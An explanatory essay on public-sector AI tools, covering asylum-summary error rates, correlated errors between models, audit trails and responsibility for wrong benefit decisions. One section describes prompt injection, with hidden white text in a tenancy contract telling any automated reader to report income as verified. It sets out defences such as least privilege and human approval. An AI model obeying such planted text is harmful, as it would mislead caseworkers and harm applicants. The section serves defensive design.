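Results from live use came out in October, after a six-month investigation by a digital-rights group. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July and failed 22% of them. Of 56 summaries given a second review, 30 failed again.

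The 22% and the pilot's 9%, which the campaigners contrast, measure different things. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's definition, under which a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or score its factual consistency at 2 or below. Specialists also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this alone does not make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a ground for removal. The live test is therefore more lenient about omissions, but stricter in counting accurate but unhelpful summaries as failures. The reported 139 passes and 45 failures also add up to 184, not 203.

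The specialists checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, a total based on the department's average caseload. Critics also object that this share is too small, but the objection is slightly misplaced because the precision of a random sample depends much more on its size than on the share of cases it covers. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate lies between about 17% and 28%, which is precise enough to act on. A better reason to enlarge the sample is that it is too small to compare nationalities or languages.

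The more serious problem is that nothing seems to have followed from the result. The pilot evaluation recommended continuous monitoring but set no failure rate at which the department would withdraw the tool. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* calls for suspending both this tool and a second one. It also claims that the summaries have no quality assurance, which is hard to reconcile with the sampling it cites. An inbox for reporting errors received seven messages in four months, but this is weak evidence that errors are rare, because officials can report only the mistakes they notice.

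Illingworth argues that because the 23 minutes saved had previously been spent reviewing the transcript, the tool may save time only to the extent that officials read less of it. But officials who already know the outline of a case may also read the full transcript faster. These two explanations have very different consequences for the applicant. The department could distinguish them by testing whether officials who use the tool still notice facts that appear only in the transcript.

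The second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises country information. In its pilot, users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of queries. Norris wrote in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor had confirmed that testing had stopped. Because country conditions keep changing, a one-off test is particularly inadequate for this tool.

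Both tools run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might well do better, but the department would have to repeat its tests to find out. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the department has promised to publish updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate, which had already found one tool's "effectiveness and reliability" to be "varied", is considering whether to investigate the tools.

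### How a summary goes wrong

A language model writes a summary by predicting likely text from the file and its instructions, not by copying facts. The likely text is usually true, but it can be false when the file is incomplete or unusual.

Suppose an applicant sent payslips for January and March but not February. Most files contain payslips for three consecutive months, so the model may write that she earned 1,780 in each of the three months. It may also report her brother's wages as hers because both appear in the same bank statement, or change "the hospital expects to discharge her in May" to "she left hospital in May". These are all hallucinations, and they read as smoothly as the correct sentences around them.

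An omission is harder to find than a hallucination, because everything in the summary may be true. A reviewer can catch an invented income by checking each sentence of the summary against the file. To catch a missing hospital letter, she has to start from the file, list the facts that matter, and check which of them the summary includes. The office's monthly test needs to include both checks.

Chatbots for the public have the same weakness, and often no official checks their answers before people read them. In 2024, reporters at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which city law forbids. In the UK government's first trial of a chatbot for its main website, published the same year, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the answers were not accurate enough for the site.

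Newer models show a similar gap between seeming helpful and being right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and administrative law was among the weakest areas. On free-text questions, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and the models whose answers seemed most relevant tended to be less correct. About half of the legal provisions the models cited were wrong or did not exist.

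These models had to answer from memory, without documents or internet access, so the figures are not error rates for a tool that can consult the statute, but they are a good reason to provide it. An office can supply the current policy manual and require a page reference for every statement. This reduces made-up statements and speeds up checking, though a model can still misread a page or cite one that does not support its statement. An ordinary program can do some checks without a language model, such as confirming that every amount in the summary appears somewhere in the file. That would expose an income the model had made up, but not one it had taken from the brother.

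### Can a second model catch the errors of the first?

The Chinese guidelines include cross-checking between several models among their measures against hallucination. How much this helps depends on how often the models err in the same cases. If two models each err in 4% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of cases, or 16 in 10,000, and the second model exposes 96% of the first one's errors. If the second model errs in half the cases where the first does, both are wrong in 2% of cases, or 200 in 10,000, and the second model exposes only half of the first one's errors.

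Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because the same cases are difficult for both models. If each model has an error rate of 4%, a joint error rate of 2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48.

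Several studies have measured such correlations. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on a general mix of questions and on a harder set. The last column below shows what the formula gives for two models that each err in 4% of cases, using these studies' average correlations.

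| Measurement | Correlation of errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (assumed) | 0 | 0.16% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, written answers | 0.25 | 1.1% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.38 | 1.6% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 1.7% |
| Chen, general mix | 0.46 | 1.9% |

None of these tasks involves benefit files, and the correlation may differ where errors are rarer. Still, the measurements are much closer to the pessimistic figure of 2% than to 0.16%.

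If one model's summary gives an income of 1,780 and another's gives 2,300, the difference alerts the caseworker to an error even if both figures are wrong. But models often make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the Colombian test, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

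Buying the second model from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but also that more accurate models have more correlated errors even when their makers and designs differ. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models using readings of their internal activity instead of their written answers. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26 against 0.36), but these pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, only slightly fewer than the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. When the readings were taken another way, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

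Adding more models does not solve the problem either. Kohli's nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. Part of that shortfall may come from ambiguous sentences, on which human readers also disagreed. On the Colombian questions, which had documented answers, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Chen found that all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, though that is only 17 problems.

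The guidelines' advice is therefore sound if an office sends a file to a caseworker whenever two models differ, which will catch some errors at little cost. It is unsound if the office skips human review when the models agree, because any errors they share would then get through.

A second model that checks the first one's work needs the original file, because it cannot notice a missing hospital letter from the summary alone. The office can also ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "the letter covers the whole delay" and "the letter does not cover the whole delay". A model that accepts both has made an error, which the office can detect without knowing the right answer. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. It cannot expose the rest, in which both models accepted the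 false statement and rejected its opposite.

### Instructions inside an applicant's document

Cross-checking is even less effective against a deliberate attack, because the same planted text may mislead both models. A language model receives the office's instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text. It has learned to tell them apart by their wording and position, but nothing in the model strictly prevents it from following a sentence in a document as if the office had written it.

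An applicant could exploit this by adding text to a tenancy contract that instructs any automated reader to describe the income as verified. She could hide the text from human readers, for example by printing it in white on a white background. A landlord or an estranged husband could also plant text in a letter that she forwards in good faith, so the office should not assume that she knew about it. A letter may even cause the same fault by accident, if it asks the reader to "disregard all earlier correspondence" and the model does so.

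The harm the attack can do depends mostly on what the office has connected to the model. If the tool can only read one file and write a summary, the worst result is a false summary. If it can also search other applicants' files, send letters or release payments, planted text might trigger any of these actions. Security engineers therefore start with least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The housing tool needs access to the current applicant's file and the policy manual, but not to the payment system.

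The second defence is to keep data and instructions as far apart as the technology allows. The office can mark documents as material to analyse, and train or instruct the model not to follow commands in them. Limiting what can pass from one step to the next is more effective. For example, a model that can do nothing else reads the payslip and may return only an amount and a date, and an ordinary program rejects any other output. This blocks a planted sentence, but not a false number. The office can also convert each document to an image and read the text back from it, which removes anything a human could not have seen.

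Finally, the tool should take no action with outside effects until an official approves it. This protects the payment system better than it protects the decision, because an official who approves a letter after reading only a manipulated summary has been deceived. She needs to see the original documents, and preferably a warning when the software finds text in them that is invisible on the page.

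The office can test these defences by having specialists attack a copy of the system with planted documents, using every route through which outside text enters, including email and uploaded photographs. If 100 attempts all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 3%. The result does not apply to methods that nobody has tried yet, so the office needs to repeat the test as attackers develop new ones.

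Germany's Federal Office for Information Security described prompt injection in 2023 as an intrinsic weakness of applications built on language models, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The centre compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but current language models offer no equivalent separation. The centre advises designing systems so that a successful attack can do little harm, and considering whether a language model is suitable at all where the remaining risk is too high.

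In the housing office, a tool that summarises one file for a caseworker who also reads the documents could probably meet that standard, but an agent that reads applicants' letters and pays claims without approval could not.

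## Audit trails: reconstructing a decision

When an AI tool makes a mistake, or someone manipulates it, the housing office has to find out what happened in each affected case. By then a year may have passed and the caseworker may have left, so the office depends on what it recorded at the time.

A log is a list of events that software records automatically. The log for one refusal might have three lines: the tool generated a summary at 11:36, user 17 opened a document at 11:38, and she saved a decision at 11:39. Even if all three lines are correct, they omit what the summary contained, which document she opened and why she refused. An audit trail links such events to the documents, rules, versions and approvals behind them, so that someone unfamiliar with the case, such as a judge or an auditor, can reconstruct the decision and check it.

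*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical events with human decisions, such as who approved a version and on what conditions. Ojewale and colleagues observe that organisations often scatter this information across software tools, configuration files and emails. An agency can therefore have extensive logs but be unable to tell which version of a tool produced a letter.

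### The questions a record has to answer

An office can work out what to record by listing what an auditor would ask about one decision, such as a refusal. The auditor needs the law as it stood on the day of the decision to judge whether the refusal was right, and the data and their source to check the facts. If the tool's output looks wrong, the cause could be the model, its settings or the office's standing instructions, so she needs the version of each. She also needs to know what the caseworker saw and did.

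The table shows a completed record for an invented case. A woman applied for housing benefit on 14 September 2026, six weeks late, and enclosed a hospital letter to explain the delay.

| An auditor's question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Which decision? | Claim 4417: refusal of a late application, 22 September 2026 |
| Which law, in which version? | Late-claims rule ("good reason"), in force since 1 January 2026; policy manual version 7, page 31 |
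| Which data, and from where? | Form, three payslips, bank statement and hospital letter, all from the applicant on 14 September, with a stored copy of each |
| Which model? | Provider's language model, version 4.2; fraud-score model of March 2026 |
| Which settings and instructions? | Randomness setting 0.2; standing instructions version 12, including "focus on financial information" |
| What did the tool produce? | Full text of the summary, with no mention of the hospital letter; fraud score 41; draft refusal |
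| What did the caseworker see, and for how long? | Summary, 2 min 5 s; August payslip, 40 s; draft refusal, 45 s; hospital letter not opened |
| What did she change, and why? | One sentence reworded, outcome unchanged; reason: "No explanation for the delay on file" |
| Who approved it? | Caseworker 17, under a delegation of 5 January 2026; no second signature required |
| What followed? | Letter sent on 23 September; appeal received on 12 October |

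An auditor with this record could find the mistake in a few minutes, although the refusal letter would have looked sound on its own. The hospital letter had been in the file for eight days, but the summary left it out and the caseworker never opened it. Her stated reason is therefore false. Where the law requires officials to weigh every relevant matter, the refusal probably cannot be upheld.

The record also suggests a cause, since the standing instructions told the model to concentrate on money. If the trail includes the approval of those instructions, the auditor may learn why nobody noticed the problem. A team leader may have approved version 12 after a test on 50 files, none of them late applications. The auditor can then search for every late claim the office refused under version 12. Most of those applicants will not have appealed, so this may be the only way to find them.

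### Reviewability

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that agencies should make automated decisions "reviewable" by keeping records of this kind for the whole process, from the decision to buy a system to any later investigation. The idea comes from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether the result was right. A judge can ask whether the official considered all the relevant information without understanding how the official's brain works. Cobbe and colleagues think a court can often review an automated process in the same way, without an explanation of the model. The auditor in the housing case, for example, did not have to look inside the language model.

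Their framework has 12 steps in four stages. Commissioning includes defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying the system. Model building covers collecting and preparing data, training and testing. Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences, and investigation covers audits and disclosure. The early stages matter because many faults arise before any application comes in. If the housing office bought its fraud score to find overpayments but now uses it to judge late applications, the case file will look normal, and the mismatch would show only in the procurement records.

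Cobbe and colleagues insist that the agency record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the manual. A rule that caseworkers must read every document is not evidence that a particular caseworker did so. Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything, because an auditor who receives too much material may not find what matters. An auditor who receives an incomplete record, however, may blame the wrong part of the process. They want each record to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people who will rely on it.

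This is a framework for deciding what to record, and they did not test it in an agency. Ojewale and colleagues wrote working software, but they leave it to later research to establish how auditors use such trails and whether having the trails changes anyone's behaviour. The case for audit trails therefore rests mostly on what investigators could not establish when they had none.

### Linking the records

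Links between records turn a log into an audit trail. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV (for "provenance"), a common vocabulary for describing these links. It distinguishes entities, such as a document or a summary; activities, such as a run of the summarising tool; and agents, meaning any person, organisation or software with some responsibility for an activity.

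In the housing case, the summarising run used the hospital letter, the payslips and the instructions, and generated the summary. The drafting run used the summary and generated the draft. The caseworker's signing used the draft and generated the decision letter. The caseworker acted on behalf of the office. Software can store these statements as a graph of points connected by arrows.

An auditor can follow the graph's arrows backwards from the decision letter to everything that contributed to it. She can also follow them forwards, so if the office learns that an employer's August payslips were wrong, she can find every summary, draft and decision that used them.

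In the graph, "used" means only that the summarising run received the hospital letter. It does not mean that the letter affected the summary, and here the letter evidently had no effect. This limit matters a good deal for language models. Ojewale and colleagues likewise note that audit trails in general establish the order of events, but not that one event caused another.

### Hash chains and outside time-stamps

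An office under investigation may be tempted to improve its records. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns any record into a short value of fixed length. Ojewale and colleagues use the function SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same value. Each entry's value depends on its own content and on the value before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

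In a toy version, each record has a number. The starting value is h₀ = 0, and each new value is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the record's number and taking the remainder after division by 97. If a manager edits entry 2 after the appeal so that the caseworker appears to have opened the hospital letter, that record's number changes from 40 to 41.

| Entry | Record's number | Original value | Value after the edit |
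|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40, edited to 41 | 27 | 28 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 39 | 88 |

The manager edited only entry 2, but every value from there on has changed. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored values, and will know from the first mismatch where to look. With the toy function, the manager could easily find a second edit that restores the old values, but with SHA-256 he could not.

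If he controls the whole file, however, he could also recalculate and store all the later values. He could also delete the last few entries, leaving a shorter but consistent chain. Ojewale and colleagues state that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. That claim is too strong for a chain that the office keeps entirely to itself.

They also mention a remedy, which is to store the hash values outside the office. Every evening, the office sends its latest value to an independent time-stamping service, which returns a signed statement of the value and the time. If the service received 39 on 22 September and the manager later rewrites the chain so that it ends in 88, the mismatch reveals the change. The service receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the applicant.

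*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for AI agents, uses a blockchain for this purpose, a ledger that many parties keep copies of. A national archive or court registry could probably work just as well, provided the agency cannot alter the records it deposits there.

None of these techniques ensures that an entry is accurate. If the software wrongly records that the caseworker opened the hospital letter, the chain preserves the false entry. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, or a change that somebody made before that evening's time-stamp.

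### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An auditor may want to rerun the tool on the old file. This works well for a rule-based program. If the result differs, something is missing from the record.

A language model may write a different summary each time because it normally chooses each word with some randomness. An office can often turn the randomness off, but small differences remain because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

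For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same request 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that other requests no longer affected the order of operations, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

An agency that runs its own model could therefore pay for repeatable results. An agency that rents a model usually depends on the provider for this, and the provider may withdraw the version it used. The office should store the original summary rather than rely on regenerating it. Reruns can still help estimate how often an error occurs. If 18 of 20 reruns leave out the hospital letter, the instructions or the model is probably at fault, and the same error will have affected other applicants.

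*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to check decisions even if the agency keeps its program secret. The agency first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, which hides the rule from outsiders but prevents the agency from changing it unnoticed. For each decision, the agency then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule, applied to that person's data, gives that result, without revealing the rule.

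This secures what they call procedural regularity, which means that the agency fixed the rule in advance and applied it to everyone. The applicant in the housing case could verify that her fraud score of 41 came from the model the office had committed to, and that nobody had adjusted it for her. This would answer much of the objection that openness helps fraudsters.

But a procedure can be applied consistently and still be unlawful. Robodebt used the same faulty income averaging for everyone and could have passed such a test. The proofs also require far more computation than the decision itself, which is manageable for a short program but a serious obstacle for a large language model. And they cannot show what the caseworker did with the score.

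### Records of AI agents

An AI agent that gathers evidence, writes to applicants and proposes an outcome may take hundreds of steps on one claim. The final file contains only what the agent collected. To judge whether the agent treated the applicant fairly, an auditor also needs to know which databases it searched, what it sent and when, what deadline it set, and who authorised these actions.

An agent's own account of its steps is a poor source, since a model's stated reasons may omit what influenced it. CAICT and Peking University's report on government agents describes a better arrangement, in which the agent reaches other systems only through a single gateway that checks its permissions, forwards each request and logs it. This log does not depend on what the agent writes about itself. For instance, if a woman was in hospital and had mentioned an operation in the office's own notes, the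 log would show that the agent sent her one letter and never searched those notes.

*AuditWeave* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records for AI-assisted office work that an auditor can navigate. Easy navigation matters as much as tamper-evidence, because nobody will read 400 entries for every claim. The office could mark the few steps that affected the applicant's position, such as a deadline or a finding that she had not proved her income, and link the routine steps to them.

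### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the agency. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this duty takes effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

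The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Since the list doesn't cover benefits tools, a provider of one could argue that a log with fairly little detail is enough.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, when a person checks the output, how errors are corrected and who is responsible for the final decision. An auditor would want all of this, but the argument is less convincing as an interpretation of the law. The legislators expressly required the verifying person's identity only for biometric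 systems, which suggests that they deliberately left other systems free of such a duty.

Other articles may lead an agency to keep similar records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that an organisation chart does not prove that an agency has met its Article 26 duty to assign competent overseers. The evidence should include a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, what triggers intervention and a record of what happened.

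Article 19 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of agencies. Other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, may set a different period.

Six months is a short time to keep records of a decision about someone's rent. In the housing case, the minimum would end on 22 March 2027. The woman appealed in October, so the office has good reason to keep her records, but another applicant may learn only the following summer that the tool was leaving out hospital letters. Robodebt's victims and the households that BOSCO refused needed years. I doubt a period can be "appropriate" to a benefits tool if it ends while people can still challenge the decisions, so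 I think an agency should treat six months as a minimum and start from the time limits for appeals and court claims.

Both duties also cover only the logs each party controls. If the provider hosts the tool, it may hold the summary while the office holds the signed letter. Both could comply even if nobody could match the summary to the letter. The contract should therefore require both parties to use the same case number and retention period. If the provider does not want to hand over its raw logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it supply a signed reference to each entry and a hash of its content. An auditor can later check that the entry she receives is the original.

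A technical standard might supply the missing fields, but the work is late. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft as of June 2026. Its European counterpart, listed in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), had only just gone out for comment. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, *Artificial intelligence*, now refers to a 2026 edition of the international standard but still lists the European version as a draft. An agency that buys a tool today therefore has to write its own list of fields.

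### Horizon: records that courts trusted

The Post Office scandal in Britain is the best-documented case of what happens when courts treat a computer's records as proof, although it involved no AI. Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, replaced paper accounts from about September 1999. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*, subpostmasters, who run the branches, suddenly began to report unexplained shortfalls, and the Post Office blamed them instead of investigating.

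Horizon recorded each transaction with its time and a user's identity, and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the difference. But this figure could be wrong. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out that the system could show losses that were not real. The version that replaced the original in 2010 could also show false losses, and the Inquiry was satisfied that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

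In 2015, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond properly, and further key presses recorded the same cash three more times. The accounts therefore showed £32,000, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Each of the four entries correctly recorded a key press, but none could show whether any cash had arrived.

Fujitsu's support staff could also insert, change or delete entries in branch accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the early version, an inserted entry could look as if someone in the branch had made it. The Post Office denied for years that remote changes were possible, until the High Court found otherwise in December 2019 in a case brought by Alan Bates and more than 500 other subpostmasters. Until 2015, the logs of the most powerful support accounts recorded when an engineer logged on and off but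 not what he did in between, so they provided no audit trail of any changes he made.

Courts trusted Horizon partly because, from 2000, English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence because Fujitsu had it. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* observes that Fujitsu could know about defects and remote access that branch operators could not see, and could provide or withhold the technical context. Fujitsu's witnesses also vouched for the system in court.

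Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall of about £26,000, had to represent himself in the High Court. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and ordered him to pay, and the costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

In *Hamilton* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss that the accused had to explain. In many of the cases, the prosecution had never obtained the detailed transaction data from Fujitsu. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

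Better protection of the stored records would not have prevented this. Fujitsu's witness statements already described checksums, which are similar to hashes, protecting the archived data. The checksums could show that an extract matched the archive, but not that the entries were accurate when they were archived. The subpostmasters needed records of known faults, of every remote change and the engineer who made it, and of the physical cash, and they needed access to those records. An applicant who disputes an AI tool's summary is in a similar position if only the provider holds the logs and it also supplies the expert who interprets them.

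### Privacy, surveillance and cost

A complete audit trail of a benefits office would gather sensitive data such as hospital letters, bank statements and suspicions of fraud in one place. Cobbe and colleagues warn that it could interest the police and surveillance programmes, and that a leak would hurt vulnerable people most. Data-protection law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats the Act's six-month period for keeping logs as a baseline for retention schedules, but an office that keeps records for years must justify doing so separately.

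Much of the conflict disappears if the trail does not contain the documents. The office can keep the hospital letter in the case file and put only a reference and a hash in the trail. When the retention period ends, it deletes the letter, and the chain stays intact because the hash has not changed. For short items such as a date of birth, the office should add a secret random number before hashing and delete it together with the data. Otherwise, an outsider could try every date until one matched. Access to the trail needs its own log, as both Cobbe and colleagues and Ojewale and colleagues recommend.

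Staff can also reasonably object that a system that records how long caseworker 17 looked at each document could be used to rank her against her colleagues. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but informing them does not limit the monitoring. The office could restrict the use of individual viewing times to appeals, audits and complaints, and give managers only team totals. This would also protect the quality of the records, because caseworkers will soon learn to leave files open without reading them if managers reward long viewing times.

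Storage costs little. If each of 10,000 claims a year adds 50 kilobytes of text to the trail, the total is 500 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Writing reasons costs more, since 30 seconds per claim adds up to about 83 hours a year, or 11 working days for one caseworker. Adapting the software and paying people who can read the results cost more still. Ojewale and colleagues note that continuous monitoring can generate millions of records, which nobody can examine without tools to filter them. An office with little money could keep full records for refusals, discretionary decisions and a random sample of simple approvals, and shorter records for the other approvals. The sample is useful because an approved claim can still be underpaid.

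### Clicks without thought

Even a complete audit trail records behaviour, not judgement. If caseworker 17 had had the hospital letter open for three minutes, she might have spent them reading it carefully or answering the telephone. A record that she never opened the letter is therefore strong evidence that she did not consider it, but opening it is only weak evidence that she did.

The Post Office's Horizon system shows how a recorded click can harm the person who made it. At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters had to accept the system's figures to go on trading, and the screen had no button for disputing them. The Post Office could then point to a record in which the subpostmaster had confirmed the accounts. An "approve" button in a benefits office has the same defect if rejecting the draft is much harder than approving it. An auditor should therefore have a record of the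 screen the official saw, including the choices it offered, as well as the choice the official made.

Written reasons can add more than viewing times do, but caseworker 17 could write the stock phrase "No explanation for the delay on file" without looking at the file. If the form had asked her to list the documents she relied on and those she set aside, she would have had to list the hospital letter or visibly omit it. The language model could also fill in that list for her, so the trail has to record whether she or the model wrote each reason and whether she changed the model's text.

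## Who is responsible when a decision is wrong

The audit trail for claim 4417 shows that caseworker 17 refused a late application without opening the hospital letter that explained the delay. It also shows that the tool's summary left out the letter, and that a team leader had approved the instructions that probably caused the omission. Which of them is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

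A person is causally responsible for a refusal if something she did or failed to do helped cause it. This includes the colleague who assigned the file to caseworker 17, because causal responsibility does not imply blame. Discipline is a sanction, from a warning to dismissal, for breaching the duties of a job. Both differ from answerability, which is the duty to explain a decision, and from liability, which is the duty to pay for the harm it causes.

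Fault for a wrong decision, the duty to answer for it and the duty to pay for it often fall on different people or bodies. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a program she had never heard of, and an agency may have to pay although none of its staff did anything wrong. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that people should be held accountable for what they contributed to a failure, because punishing the wrong people gives nobody a reason to act differently. He adds that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for those who contributed.

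### Why deciding is not enough

Governments that call the official responsible usually rely on a short argument:

1. Whoever makes a decision is responsible for it.
2. The official makes the decision.
3. So the official is responsible for it.

Legally, the official makes the decision, because her signature gives the refusal its legal effect. Whether she makes it in practice depends on her review, and the experiments on human review give little reason to assume that such review is effective. Caseworker 17 spent three and a half minutes on the file and saw a summary that had already determined what she would consider.

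An agency could make the claim true by giving her more time, but it would lose some of the benefit it bought the tool for. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses cancer where no specialist is available, and writes that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machine. This slightly overstates the problem, because checking a good draft can be quicker than writing one, but an office that wants to save reading time still faces the conflict.

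The claim that whoever decides is responsible also has a problem, because people are usually thought to deserve blame only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. Caseworker 17 did not know about the letter. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it is deliberate or negligent, and hers may have been negligent because the letter was in the file. He is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice, because they usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. He would ask which alternatives were realistically open. Caseworker 17 could have read every document and missed her daily target, or told her manager that the target left no time for reading. If either alternative was realistic, her excuse is weaker, but she still has one.

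People seem to feel less responsible for a bad outcome when they had no choice of action. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

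Participants could also reject all the actions offered, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call an option that cannot solve the problem a "pseudo-choice". A caseworker who may reject the tool's draft but has no time to prepare another decision is in a similar position. Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, and the drone task did not affect whether anyone could pay their rent. Still, an official who feels that she cannot control the outcome has less reason to look for errors.

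The argument best supports making the official answerable for the decision. The law can treat a decision as hers even if she barely understood it, so that the applicant has somebody to ask and a court has something to review. It does not follow that she deserves blame or discipline, that she should pay, or that she is the only person responsible.

### Many hands

The political theorist Thompson (1980) called the difficulty of finding the others "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Those who contributed to the decision on claim 4417 include the provider's engineers, the people who bought the tool, the team leader who tested the instructions on 50 files that included no late claims, the manager who set the workload, and caseworker 17.

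When a decision is wrong, people often blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks organisations should pay fines and compensation, but he objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members then all share the blame equally or all escape it.

He would instead pursue individuals further than inquiries usually do. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because every possible substitute could say the same, leaving nobody responsible. A senior official also cannot excuse herself by showing that she did not foresee the particular mistake. The manager could not have known that this hospital letter would go unread, but she should have known that people who rush through 60 files a day miss documents. It also helps to describe the failure precisely, because there may be no good answer to who is responsible for the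 wrong refusals, even when an inquiry can name the person who approved the instructions without testing a late claim.

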